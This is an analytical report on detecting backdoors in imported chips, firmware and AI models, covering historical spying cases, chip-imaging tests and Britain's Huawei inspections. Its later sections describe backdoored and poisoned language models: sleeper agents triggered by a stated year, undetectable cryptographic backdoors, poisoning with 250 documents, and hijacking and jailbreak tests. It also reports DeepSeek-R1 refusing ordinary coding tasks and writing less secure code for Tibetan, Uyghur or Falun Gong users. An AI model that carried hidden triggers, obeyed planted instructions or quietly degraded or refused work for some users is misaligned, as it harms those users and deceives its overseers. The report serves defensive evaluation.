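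Bloomberg reported in 2021 that the Pentagon had insisted on Dual_EC and that the intruders were Chinese. Neither claim has public proof. The intruders needed to change only one constant to use the weakness themselves, and Juniper's customers included the US government. This case supports Nvidia's warning about built-in access better than the Clipper Chip does, because outsiders exploited a mechanism that someone else had probably designed for spying.

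### Trackers in AI servers

The trackers that Reuters reported in August 2025 are the closest the public record comes to secret tampering with AI hardware. Reuters cited two people with direct knowledge, according to Nation Thailand's *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* (2025). US agents put the trackers in packaging and sometimes inside the servers. The shipments included Dell and Super Micro servers with Nvidia and AMD chips, according to *US Reportedly Hid Trackers in Shipments to Monitor AI Chips* (Crouse, 2025).

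The account of U.S. authorities secretly tracking AI shipments is plausible. Fortune's *U.S. secretly tracked AI shipments to see if they ended up* (2025) reports that American law enforcement has used location trackers for decades, and that the tactic applied only to selected shipments under investigation. Such a tracker is not a backdoor, because it reports a shipment's location and does not read data or control the server. But an agent who hides one inside a server has the same opportunity to install a backdoor as the NSA staff who opened routers. It is unclear from the reports whether any of the servers were bound for buyers in allied countries, and no better-documented case involving AI servers has emerged in 2025 or 2026.

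### The African Union and Supermicro

In January 2018 the French newspaper *Le Monde* reported that the African Union's headquarters in Addis Ababa, which China had built and paid for, had been sending data to Shanghai every night for five years. Technicians had noticed in January 2017 that network traffic peaked between midnight and 2 a.m., when the offices were almost empty. The organisation then replaced its servers, and a search found microphones in desks and walls.

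The newspaper relied on anonymous sources inside the organisation. China called the story absurd, and African Union leaders publicly dismissed it. Nobody has released network logs or the old servers. Even if the transfers took place, the culprit might have used either a backdoor in the equipment or the passwords of the people who installed it. The accusation is more specific than China's accusation about the H20 because it includes times, a destination and a response by the alleged victim, but outsiders cannot check any of these details.

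In October 2018, *Bloomberg Businessweek* reported that Chinese military agents had added chips about the size of a grain of rice to server boards for Supermicro, an American company, at factories in China. The chips supposedly gave attackers access through the baseboard management controller, which can control the whole server. According to the magazine, almost 30 companies were affected, including Apple and Amazon, and 17 people had confirmed parts of the story.

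Apple, Amazon and Supermicro issued unusually detailed denials. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt Apple and Amazon. An outside firm that Supermicro hired tested samples of its boards and found no malicious hardware. Bloomberg stood by its story and published a longer version in 2021, but nobody has produced a board with the implant. Thousands of these boards were supposedly in use, and a single one would have settled the question, so the fact that none has surfaced counts heavily against the story as published. The method is still possible, because the NSA's interceptions show that an agency with access to the hardware can add an implant, and the management controller would be a sensible place to attach it.

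### Why the known cases are a poor sample

The proven cases show that governments have planted hidden access in exported products, including those sold to allies. They do not show how common the practice is, because successful operations stay out of the record. Counting cases would also be a bad way to compare the United States and China, because much of the evidence against the United States comes from Snowden's files and the CIA's own history, and no comparable leak has come from inside China's intelligence agencies.

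There may be more cases than those publicly known. According to a fact sheet that Swiss defence officials gave GPDel, the parliamentary delegation that oversees Swiss intelligence, in 2007, many makers of encryption equipment deliberately weakened devices for certain customers, and American intelligence and some of its allies were behind the practice. The fact sheet did not name Crypto AG. The delegation had followed the police inquiry into the company in 1994, but nobody told it until 2019 that foreign intelligence services were behind the firm.

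No customer in the four proven cases discovered the access by examining equipment it had bought. Leaked files exposed Crypto AG and the interceptions, Microsoft's researchers found the Dual_EC weakness by reading a published standard, and Juniper itself found the altered code. The lack of a proven backdoor in AI chips is therefore only mildly reassuring. If a backdoor had a 5% chance of exposure each year, one planted in 2020 would have about a 74% chance of still being secret in 2026. The 5% is an invented figure, but it is high compared with Crypto AG, where proof came 50 years after the company's purchase.

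Crypto AG's customers sent their encrypted messages by radio, so the NSA could collect them without further access to the machines. A spy who weakened an AI chip, however, would usually still need a way to get data out of the building. The exception is a weakness in the chip's own encryption. Confidential computing depends on secret keys, and a flawed key generator could expose data to anyone able to copy the encrypted traffic, much as Dual_EC could.

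### What each side makes of the record

Crypto AG is a problem for people who favour relying on allied suppliers. They reply that a free press and parliamentary inquiries eventually expose such operations in democracies, while an operation run from Beijing might stay secret permanently. That is probably true, but exposure took a long time in this case, and the Swiss intelligence service did not tell successive defence ministers about the operation for about 25 years.

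Fear of losing customers did not prevent the operation either. Foreign governments hardly protested in 2020, and Swissinfo suggests this was because any comment would have revealed their own negligence. The commercial damage fell on Crypto AG's successor companies, whose export licences the Swiss government suspended after the CIA had sold the business. Cisco's complaint to the White House is better evidence that companies care about foreign trust, though Cisco could do no more than complain. Judging by these cases, an ally is a safer supplier than an adversary mainly because it has less reason to harm the buyer, but it may be just as interested in reading the buyer's messages.

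GPDel concluded that the Swiss government can be sure of secure encryption only if it buys from a Swiss-owned company that develops and makes its equipment in Switzerland. This comes close to endorsing the view that no foreign supplier should be in control. Buying this way is possible for encryption because the industry is small, but few countries could do the same for AI chips. Domestic suppliers can also be a risk. According to the report, a different Swiss company sold insecure devices to the federal government, including its intelligence services.

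The ability to check their own machines protected the Swiss. According to GPDel, every examination found that Crypto AG had supplied the Swiss authorities with sound machines, and officials found and repaired weaknesses in several other types of device. They could do this because they had their own cryptographers, knew their suppliers well and could influence the designs. This supports the case for trusting only what can be verified, but the failed test of 1982–83 shows how much harder it was to check an exported machine without its designers' help. The difficulty with Dual_EC was different, because researchers publicly explained the danger in 2007 and Juniper still added the generator to its firewalls a year later.

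Some of the open cases could still be settled. The Supermicro case would be settled if independent laboratories could examine a board with the implant and trace its history. The old servers or network logs might settle the African Union case. For Dual_EC, the NSA could publish its records on how the constants were chosen. Reuters reported in 2020 that the agency had told Senator Ron Wyden's staff it had written a "lessons learned" report on the affair, and later said it could not find the report.

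To show that an AI chip has a backdoor, investigators would need to find a specific input that makes the chip do something undocumented, and other laboratories would have to be able to repeat the test on chips they had bought themselves. Investigators would then need design records or testimony showing that someone added the behaviour on purpose. Showing that a chip has no backdoor is harder, since no disclosure can prove that every trigger has been tried. A maker could come closest by letting outsiders study the complete design and confirm that the chips on sale match it.

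## Can a buyer find a backdoor in chips and firmware?

To confirm that a chip matches its design, a buyer has to inspect the circuit with an electron microscope, which requires the original design and a chip the owner is willing to destroy. Inspection works even if nobody knows the backdoor's trigger. Running the chip can miss a backdoor because the trigger may be a single input, and there are too many possible inputs to test. Engineers can also measure a chip's power use and timing for signs of extra circuitry, but they need readings from a chip they know is clean, and normal variation between chips can hide a small addition.

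### Comparing a chip with its design

In *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, Puschner, Moos and colleagues tested this method on four chips, each from a different manufacturing generation. Generations are named in nanometres (nm), with smaller numbers indicating finer circuitry. Moos had designed the chips, so the researchers knew what the factory should have made.

Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* describes a test in which a "red team" made ten small changes per chip and a "blue team" tried to find them without being told where they were. The red team could not alter finished chips, so it altered the design files. This did not change the blue team's task, which was to find every place where the chip and the files differed. The blue team ground and etched away the back of each chip, photographed the lowest layer and used software to compare the images with the design,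 cell by cell. (A cell is a small block of circuitry that usually performs one logical operation.) It found 37 of the 40 changes among 3.4 million cells.

| Generation | Cells | Changes found | False alarms | Time to take the images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 10 of 10 | 136 | About 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 10 of 10 | 6 | About 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 10 of 10 | 15 | About 53 hours |
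| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 7 of 10 | 360 | About 36 hours |

The three missed changes were all on the 28 nm chip, where the red team had swapped one working cell for another. At that size, a speck of dust can hide a whole row of cells. The false alarms matter less, because a person can check a few hundred cells by eye. Puschner said the results were grounds for "cautious optimism", and the researchers expected better results with a clean room and better software.

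AI chips are much larger than the chips in these tests and have finer features. The blue team photographed between one and two square millimetres of each chip, while Nvidia's H100 measures 814 square millimetres. At the speed of the 28 nm test, one microscope would need about 30,000 hours, or almost three and a half years, to photograph an H100. A government laboratory could shorten this by using several faster microscopes, but nobody has published a comparable test of a leading AI chip.

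Better images would not solve the whole problem. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same images with improved software and detected all of the red team's changes. But they also found pairs of cells that look the same but do different things. The 28 nm chip had five such pairs, the 40 nm and 90 nm chips had one each, and the 65 nm chip had some that were nearly identical. Using the design of a small processor, they showed that a backdoor built from such cells would work and would not be visible in images of this kind.

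More expensive imaging, which also picks up differences in how the factory treated the silicon, might tell some of these pairs apart. As a simpler remedy, Dorschel and colleagues suggest that designers avoid look-alike cells in sensitive products. They expect this to add little to a chip's size and slow it only slightly. A large buyer could make this a condition of purchase, but it couldn't change the cells in chips it already owned.

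X-rays can in principle show a chip's interior without destroying it, but the sharpest methods need a particle accelerator. In 2024, researchers at the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland imaged part of a modern processor at a resolution of 4 nm, but they had to cut a tiny sample out of the chip first.

### When the designer is the suspect

Puschner and colleagues assumed that the designer was honest and that any tampering happened at the factory or in transit. A buyer cannot assume this if it fears that the supplier state might pressure the designer. A trojan already in the design files would not show up as a mismatch between the files and the chip.

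In *Evil from Within*, Warnecke, Speith and colleagues (2023) put a hardware trojan into a commercial AI accelerator. The trojan made a traffic-sign system read a stop sign as a right-of-way sign whenever a certain pattern appeared in the picture. It enlarged the circuit by only 0.24% and did not slow it down. The AI model's files stayed unchanged, so checks on the model would find nothing.

If the designer or one of its suppliers planted such a trojan, inspectors would have no clean circuit to compare with. They would have to work out what the whole circuit does, which Warnecke and colleagues call the only viable option and a difficult one. But the attacker needs access both before or during manufacture and after delivery, when the trojan has to be activated. A ministry that controls its own updates and guards its building therefore has a second chance to stop the attack.

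The best time to look for a trojan is before manufacture, when engineers can still read the chip's design as code. *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (2026) surveys the use of AI models to identify what in a design needs protecting, plan security tests and help build formal proofs. Its case study is an accelerator design that Nvidia has published. Nvidia does not publish the designs of its data centre chips, so a foreign buyer could have such checks run only if Nvidia showed those designs to the buyer or an outside laboratory.

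Designers can also try to leave a dishonest factory no room for tampering. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* describes a contest at the 7 nm generation, which is much closer to today's AI chips. Four teams with 23 chip designers hardened their layouts against three attackers. Even the best layouts had some weaknesses the attackers could exploit.

### How many servers to open

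A buyer who destroys a chip to inspect it learns about other chips only if they are identical. Suppose someone altered one of a defence ministry's 10,000 AI servers on its way to the data centre. If inspectors open 500 servers at random, they have a 5% chance of including the altered one. For a 95% chance, they must open 9,500. That number falls quickly if the attacker altered more servers.

| Servers altered out of 10,000 | Chance that 500 random inspections include at least one | Inspections needed for a 95% chance |
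|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 9,500 |
| 10 | 40% | About 2,590 |
| 100 | 99.4% | About 294 |
| 10,000 | 100% | 1 |

These figures assume that inspectors always recognise an altered server when they open it. If they recognise it only 90% of the time, even opening all 10,000 cannot give them a 95% chance of finding a single altered one.

Comparing chips with a clean design fails when the trojan was in the original design, because every chip contains it and the inspectors have no clean design to use. Sampling fails when an agency has intercepted and altered a single server. That server differs from thousands of clean ones, but the inspectors may never open it.

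The number of servers a ministry can check also depends on what it is looking for. Opening a case to look for an added part leaves the server usable, so a ministry with enough time could check every server that way. Photographing an AI chip's circuits destroys the chip, and a ministry that did this to 9,500 of its 10,000 servers would have 500 left. A precaution that destroys no servers is to decide at random, after delivery, which ones will do the most sensitive work. If the ministry picks 200, a single altered server has only a 2% chance of being one of them, and the attacker cannot improve that chance by learning the ministry's plans in advance.

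### Britain's inspection of Huawei

Britain's inspection of Huawei has produced the fullest public record of a government examining the internal workings of a foreign supplier's products. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury in November 2010 under an agreement between Huawei and the British government. Huawei owned the centre and gave it the source code for products used in British networks. Staff needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services.

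Huawei therefore employed the people who judged its products. In 2013 the British parliament's intelligence committee called this a "self-policing arrangement" that was unlikely to provide enough assurance, as quoted in Information Age's *MPs unconvinced by Huawei’s cyber security unit, “the Cell”*. The committee wanted GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, to staff the centre. After the UK Government's review, *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013), Huawei kept ownership of the centre, but GCHQ took the lead in senior appointments and a new board oversaw the work. The head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of GCHQ, later chaired the board, with a Huawei executive as deputy.

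Ernst & Young audited the centre's independence every year. Its findings for 2020, published in the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021*, were administrative. For example, Huawei had delivered six of nine hardware requests late, but this did not affect the centre's work. The same report described a more serious problem, which was that a contractual matter had limited the NCSC's freedom to choose which products the centre examined.

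The inspectors read source code, but network equipment runs binaries, the machine instructions that a compiler produces from source code. Huawei built the binaries in China. To check that the two matched, the centre had to make its own build from the source code and compare it with the version Huawei shipped. The board calls a match "binary equivalence". A backdoor added while building the shipped version should show up as a difference.

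The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019* describes an attempt to match source code to the finished software for four products. The work was unfinished but had exposed deeper problems in how Huawei built its software. Huawei's build computers contained leftovers from earlier jobs, some of its tools could produce different binaries from the same source code, and components with the same version number differed significantly. More than eight years after HCSEC opened, the board could not be confident that the code its inspectors had read was the code running in British networks.

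The centre made progress in 2019, matching eight product builds, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020*, but the board called this "a bespoke project" and doubted that it would last. Huawei provided matching code for eight builds in 2020 and promised that from that December it would do so for every official release of its network products sold in Britain. Differences between customers added to the centre's work, and in 2019 it had to analyse five versions of one 5G base station for four operators. It had no evidence that other countries used the same versions, so it could not rely on inspections done elsewhere.

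The inspectors were much better at finding flaws. In 2018 a staff of 38 completed 39 product evaluations and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to British operators, including default passwords, weak encryption and memory errors that an attacker could reach from the public network. They reported significantly more in 2019. At least one vulnerability that year was nationally significant, and Britain delayed giving Huawei the full details while it worked out how to protect British networks. Huawei repaired critical flaws in its fixed-line equipment that year, but the repair introduced another major flaw.

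The HCSEC Oversight Board's confidence fell as the inspectors learned more. In its *Annual Report 2016*, the board was still confident in the centre's assurance. In 2018 it said it could provide "only limited assurance" that Britain had sufficiently reduced the risks, as quoted in ITPro's *UK gov*. By the end of 2020 Huawei had fixed every vulnerability the centre had reported, yet the board still saw "no overall improvement" in the quality of Huawei's software engineering and security.

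The 2019 and 2020 reports both say the NCSC believes the defects did not result from Chinese state interference. The defects were basic and widespread, which points to poor engineering, and an intelligence agency would have little reason to scatter flaws that its rivals could use. However, one deliberate flaw would be hard to pick out among hundreds of accidental ones. The NCSC's statement applies only to the defects the centre found, and it does not rule out a backdoor that the centre missed or mistook for a bug.

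US sanctions on Huawei also disrupted the inspections. From May 2019 they covered the centre, because it was part of Huawei's British company, and delayed some of its testing tools. In November 2020 the centre moved to a new company to escape the sanctions. Huawei had begun to replace American parts in its products, so the inspectors expected to need more effort and skill to examine the hardware. The same concern led to Britain's decision to remove Huawei from its 5G networks. The board's work has since ended, according to TelcoTitans' *UK government shutters Huawei oversight committee despite continued presence*, although British networks still contain Huawei equipment.

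### Why reading the source code is not enough

Even if the source code is clean and the build computers are secure, the buyer still has to trust the compiler. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, made this argument in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. He described a compiler that added a backdoor whenever it compiled the program that checks passwords. The altered compiler also passed this behaviour on to new versions of itself. A reviewer could then read all the source code, including the compiler's, and find nothing wrong.

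Ken Thompson concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself". He added that tampering with code becomes harder to detect at lower levels of the machine. No buyer can create a whole computer system alone, so a buyer who took his conclusion literally could not trust any system.

Reproducible builds can help a buyer find some backdoors. A build is reproducible if anyone who compiles the same source code with the same tools gets an identical binary. Independent groups in different countries can build the program and compare results. If an intruder has tampered with the vendor's build computer, the vendor's version will differ from everyone else's. Huawei's tools could not reliably produce identical binaries because some of them gave varying results.

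If all the groups use the same altered compiler, however, their identical results will contain the same backdoor. The computer scientist David A. Wheeler developed a way to test for this, using a second compiler from an unrelated source:

1. The tester uses the second compiler to compile the suspect compiler's source code.
2. The tester uses the resulting program to compile the same source code again.
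3. The tester compares the final result with the suspect compiler's binary.

If the source code is genuine and the builds are reproducible, the two binaries should be identical. Any difference needs explaining. The test misses a backdoor only if the second compiler contains a matching one, which is unlikely if its makers had no connection with the first.

The method shows that a binary matches its source code, but not that the source code is safe. Similarly, comparing a chip with its design doesn't show that the design is safe.

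Even so, openness can help to establish intent. In 2024 Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logins on a test computer had become slightly slow, and traced this to a backdoor in XZ Utils, a widely used open-source compression program. Part of the backdoor was in the packages that users downloaded but not in the project's public source code. The project's public records showed which contributor had added the backdoor and how that person had gained the other developers' trust over more than two years, which made it clear that the backdoor was deliberate. If XZ had been a closed product, Freund might not have been able to trace the slow logins to a backdoor.

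### Checking the firmware in an AI server

Buyers can find and fix many firmware flaws. In August 2026, the security company runZero disclosed more than a dozen new ones in servers' baseboard management controllers. TechRadar's *Buggy microcontrollers making up some of the world's most important servers* lists products from HPE, Dell, Supermicro, Lenovo and Huawei among those affected, so both American and Chinese brands have flaws. Scans found 86,000 such controllers exposed to the internet.

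Owners are often slow to act on flaws they could know about. Plumb (2026), in *A 13-year-old flaw is exposing tens of thousands of data center management*, reports that more than 36,000 controllers on the internet still had a 13-year-old vulnerability. In October, Harper (2026), in *Critical UEFI Flaw Exposes Millions Of Servers To Hijacking Threat*, described a newly revealed attack on the firmware that starts a server. The attack exploits the same general kind of memory error as the one in the login routine that Thomas and Francillon used to show how a backdoor can pass for a bug.

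Firmware is easier to check than silicon because copying it does no damage, so the ministry can check all 10,000 servers instead of a sample. It can copy the firmware from each server and compute a short digital fingerprint of each copy. If the servers should all be running the same version, an altered copy will have a different fingerprint. The inspectors should read the memory chip directly where they can, since a compromised controller could return a false copy. Comparing fingerprints would expose tampering with individual servers, but not a backdoor in an official update that the vendor had signed and sent to everyone.

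Finding that kind of backdoor requires examining the code. The Open Compute Project, an industry group for data centre hardware, runs a scheme in which approved laboratories review vendors' firmware and publish a summary of each review. The summary includes the fingerprint of the version examined, so buyers can check that they are running the same one. This deals with the problem that held up the British inspectors for years, although buyers still have to trust the laboratory's judgement.

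Some firmware is open for anyone to read. *Lights Out* (todb, 2026) disclosed critical flaws in OpenBMC, a widely used open-source program for management controllers. One flaw let attackers bypass the login. Open code can therefore go unchecked for a long time, but outsiders can confirm a flaw, repair it and see who introduced it without the vendor's permission. Nvidia published the source code for part of its graphics driver in 2022, but the firmware that runs on the chip itself remained closed.

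Caliptra applies the open approach to hardware. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia announced it in 2022 as a small security block that chip makers can build into larger chips. When a device starts, the block records which firmware is loading and can report it through remote attestation. Anyone can study the block's circuit description and firmware. But the chip maker puts the block inside its own closed chip, and a buyer cannot easily confirm that the finished silicon contains the published design. Attestation also does not show that the firmware it identifies is safe.

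It is also difficult to rely on a chip's own security features to show that it is trustworthy. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which considers how rival states could check each other's AI work, points out that Nvidia's leading chips use a general-purpose processor where a dedicated security module would be safer. It predicts that the security mechanisms built into today's AI chips will have unfixable design flaws unless governments and companies make a major effort, perhaps even replacing millions of chips. It proposes using separate devices for checking instead. An allied ministry could do this by buying equipment from another supplier to monitor all data leaving its cluster. That would help against data theft, but not against a chip that produces wrong results.

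### Trusted factories

The US Department of Defense has tried to control the factories that make its chips so that it needs to inspect the chips less. Its Trusted Foundry programme began in 2004 with IBM, and the department now accredits a range of chip designers, plants and other suppliers that meet its security rules. Keeping a trusted source proved hard. In 2015 IBM transferred its chip plants to GlobalFoundries, which was then owned by an Abu Dhabi government investment fund. In 2018 GlobalFoundries stopped developing the most advanced manufacturing processes, so it could not make leading AI chips.

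By 2020 Pentagon officials were describing a shift to "zero trust", in which the department would assume no factory is safe and rely on evidence about the chips themselves. That requires the kinds of test that work least well on advanced chips. The government has also kept funding secure factories. In 2024 it awarded Intel up to $3 billion for a "Secure Enclave" to make advanced chips for defence.

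These schemes protect the Pentagon from tampering in foreign factories. An allied ministry that bought chips from an accredited American plant would gain some protection against tampering by third countries, but none against tampering requested by the US government, which runs the accreditation. The ministry would also have to trust that the plant is secure, because the scheme gives foreign customers no right to inspect it.

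### What would satisfy a sceptical buyer

No test could prove to the ministry that its cluster has no backdoor. It could still ask for evidence that would make the main kinds of tampering difficult to hide:

- **Firmware.** The vendor would open the source code to independent inspectors, make its builds reproducible and publish a fingerprint for every release. The ministry would check all its servers against these fingerprints after each update.
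- **Manufacture.** The designer would give a laboratory the full layout under a confidentiality agreement and avoid look-alike cells. The ministry would pick chips at random from its own delivery for the laboratory to destroy and photograph.
- **Design.** Outside engineers would examine the design before manufacture, including any circuit blocks that the designer had bought from other companies.
- **Delivery.** The ministry's staff would seal the crates at the factory, accompany them and compare each server's parts with a reference server on arrival.

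Inspectors should choose what they examine, and the vendor should have no power over their jobs or budget. Britain met the first condition imperfectly and needed oversight and audits to meet the second.

The evidence on the design would remain the weakest. Reviewers could miss a trojan among billions of transistors, or mistake a deliberate flaw for an accident. The ministry could rely less on reviewers by running a sample of its jobs on chips from two unconnected designers and comparing the results. Small rounding differences are normal, but a photograph classified as a tank on one chip and a bus on the other would warrant investigation. The comparison would catch a trojan only if the sample included its trigger.

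Whether a vendor would agree to all this depends on how much it wants the sale. Huawei accepted the centre in Banbury because it wanted to keep selling to British networks, but a single ministry ordering 10,000 servers has less to offer Nvidia. Several allied governments could negotiate together and share one laboratory, but they would also have to insist on identical chips and firmware, because inspectors in one country would learn little about a different version sold in another.

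## Can a buyer find a backdoor in an AI model?

An AI model is harder to inspect than a chip in one respect, because nobody has a design to compare it with. Its behaviour comes from billions of numbers, called weights, that are set during training, and even its developers can't explain what most of them do. Outsiders can't rebuild a model to check it, as they can with reproducible software, because publishers seldom release their training data and few buyers could afford to repeat the training. A buyer can only test how the model behaves or search its weights for signs of tampering.

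### Why ordinary tests miss a trigger

A model with a backdoor behaves normally on almost every input but differently when a trigger appears. IARPA (2024), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, describes an image model that classifies people as soldiers or civilians by whether they wear fatigues. An attacker could train it to classify anyone with a certain patch as a civilian. On photographs without the patch, the model would be as accurate as one with no backdoor.

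Language models can also behave normally until a trigger appears. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained one to write secure code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when they gave it as 2024. A buyer who tested that model only with the year set to 2023 would have found nothing wrong. Later safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour.

A tester who knew the trigger could confirm such a backdoor with a few prompts. Without the trigger, the tester would have too many possibilities to try. If the trigger is a three-word phrase from a vocabulary of 20,000 words, there are 8 trillion possible phrases, and trying them all at 1,000 prompts a second would take about 250 years. Four-word phrases would take 5 million years. A test set of 10,000 random three-word phrases would have about one chance in 800 million of including the right one.

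The real search may be easier, since most random phrases make no sense. Microsoft's researchers also found that many backdoored models react to a partial or approximate version of their trigger, as longform.social recounts. But a trigger can also be an abstract concept or the context of a conversation, as Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*. The tester must also recognise that the answer is wrong, which is easy if the model produces gibberish but hard if it leaves one flaw in 200 lines of good code.

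### What the undetectability theorem proves

Some backdoors would escape even a very skilled tester. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it make a tiny change to any application, such as altering the last digits of the amount, so that the model approves the loan. The bank can check the model against its own records and still find it accurate.

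Goldwasser and colleagues proved that any classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, can be given a backdoor that a tester cannot find just by sending inputs and reading the answers. The proof relies on digital signatures, the technique vendors use to sign firmware. The altered model changes its answer only for inputs that carry a valid signature, which nobody can forge without the key. Even a tester who could query both the clean and altered models could not find, in any practical amount of time, an input on which they differ. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist, and most online commerce depends on the same assumption.

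An inspector who could read the weights might notice the part of the model that checks signatures. For two simple kinds of model, however, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a backdoor can be hidden even from an inspector who has the complete model and its training data. The dishonest company follows the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers it uses. No efficient test can then tell the result from a clean model. The proof assumes that certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve in practice, which cryptographers believe but have not proved.

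The proof about readable weights covers a method called random Fourier features and networks with a single hidden layer, so it doesn't extend to today's language models, which have dozens of layers. The proof about query access is more relevant, because a customer of a hosted model can only send prompts and read answers. In 2024 Andis Draguns and colleagues used similar cryptographic ideas to build backdoors in transformers, the type of network behind language models. Testers could not activate these backdoors without the trigger, even with access to the weights, though a careful inspector might still notice the components added to the network.

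The theorem shows that passing a test can't prove a model has no backdoor, but it isn't evidence that real attackers use backdoors of this kind. Goldwasser and colleagues think that a backdoor planted through altered training data would probably leave traces that an inspector with access to the weights could find.

### How much poisoned data an attacker needs

Poisoning means getting harmful documents into the text a model learns from. Developers collect much of that text from the public internet, so the attacker could be someone other than the supplier or its government. Researchers had generally assumed that an attacker would need to control a certain percentage of the text, which would make the largest models the hardest to poison.

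Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that 250 poisoned documents reliably planted a backdoor in models of every size they tested. The researchers, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The larger models learned from more text, up to 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the text and checked whether a trigger phrase made each model produce gibberish. A hundred documents did not work reliably.

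An attacker needed no more documents for the largest dataset than for the smallest, which had 6 billion tokens. In the largest, 250 were enough, although they made up only about 0.00016% of the text. If the required percentage had stayed the same, the attacker would have needed almost 11,000. Anyone with a few websites could write 250 documents.

The experiment tested a very simple behaviour, breaking into gibberish, which is a nuisance that a model's owner would soon notice. Teaching a model to put subtle flaws into code for one country's ministries might take far more documents, or might not work at all. Some of today's open-weight models are about 200 times the size of the largest one in the experiment. The researchers put the documents directly into the training data, whereas a real attacker would have to get them past the developer's filters. For a buyer, the main implication is that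 a model from an honest company in an allied country could still contain a backdoor planted by an outsider.

### DeepSeek's code for Tibet

*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the American security company CrowdStrike, reports the best-known test of a supplied model for trigger-like behaviour. It covers DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight Chinese model with 671 billion parameters. CrowdStrike ran the weights itself so that no filter in DeepSeek's app could affect the answers. It wrote 50 coding tasks and added details that should not have mattered, such as a customer "based in Tibet" or "run by the Falun Gong", a spiritual movement banned in China. It ran each task five times with each of 121 combinations of details, for a total of 30,250 prompts per model tested.

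When the prompt included no added details, 19% of R1's programs were vulnerable. When it said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, 27.2% had severe flaws. The difference is about eight percentage points, which CrowdStrike describes as an increase of almost 50%. In a follow-up test, R1 built a website for a Uyghur group without any check on who was logging in, so anyone could open the administrators' page. A football fan club's website had much milder flaws. R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, sometimes after planning the whole program.

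In the Tibet test, 68 of 250 programs were vulnerable, compared with about 48 expected at the baseline rate. If the programs were independent, chance would produce a gap that large in only about one combination in 1,000, and CrowdStrike tested 121 combinations. Another AI model graded the code, and its verdicts on vulnerable code were 91% accurate in a sample of 85 that a person had also graded. Grading errors don't easily explain why mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong in particular led to significantly less secure code.

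CrowdStrike could not establish the cause but thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and training for that purpose may have taught R1 to associate these groups with bad things in general. This is more plausible than sabotage because a spy would want a flaw that appears reliably and in a known place, while R1's flaws varied and most of its programs for Tibet had no severe ones. A deliberate but weak effect would look the same from outside, though DeepSeek's training records could show whether the flaws were intended.

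CrowdStrike calls the refusals an "intrinsic kill switch", but outsiders cannot operate them as they could an ordinary kill switch. A buyer can discover this restriction by testing. The effects can also pass from one model to another. CrowdStrike found that a smaller model, made by training Meta's Llama on R1's answers, often showed stronger biases than R1. A buyer who checked only the base model's origin would have considered the smaller model American.

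### What the US government found in Chinese models

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tests Chinese models for the US government. Two of its measures, hijacking and jailbreaking, concern security. Hijacking means hiding instructions in something an AI agent reads, such as an email, so that the agent works for the attacker. A jailbreak is a prompt worded to get around a model's refusals. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* announced the earliest results in the table, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) is a more recent full assessment. The last row comes from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute.

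| Model | Published | Subjects tested | Main findings on security or politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | September 2025 | Capability, cost, security, censorship | Agents running R1-0528 were 12 times more likely than US ones to obey hijackers; under a common jailbreak it answered 94% of malicious requests, against 8% for US models |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | Capability, censorship | Agreed with about 26% of Communist Party talking points in Chinese and 7% in English |
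| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | Capability, cost | None reported |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Capability, hijacking, safeguards | No publicly known hijacking attack succeeded; never refused to help develop software exploits in a practical test |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Cyberattack skills, safeguards | Safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks |

None of the five evaluations reports a hidden trigger or a search for one. They document weak safeguards, political bias and, in DeepSeek's case, poor resistance to hijacking. These faults are serious in a model that handles a ministry's email, but they are vulnerabilities or overt policy choices, not backdoors. The faults also vary between models. GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking better than the other open-weight models in the comparison, but less well than closed American ones.

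The security company Irregular has reported similar problems in a newer version, GLM-5.3. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the model completed three of 13 complex simulated cyberattacks at least once and repeatedly ignored instructions in separate tests. Ignoring instructions makes a model unreliable, but it is not evidence of a backdoor unless someone can choose when it happens.

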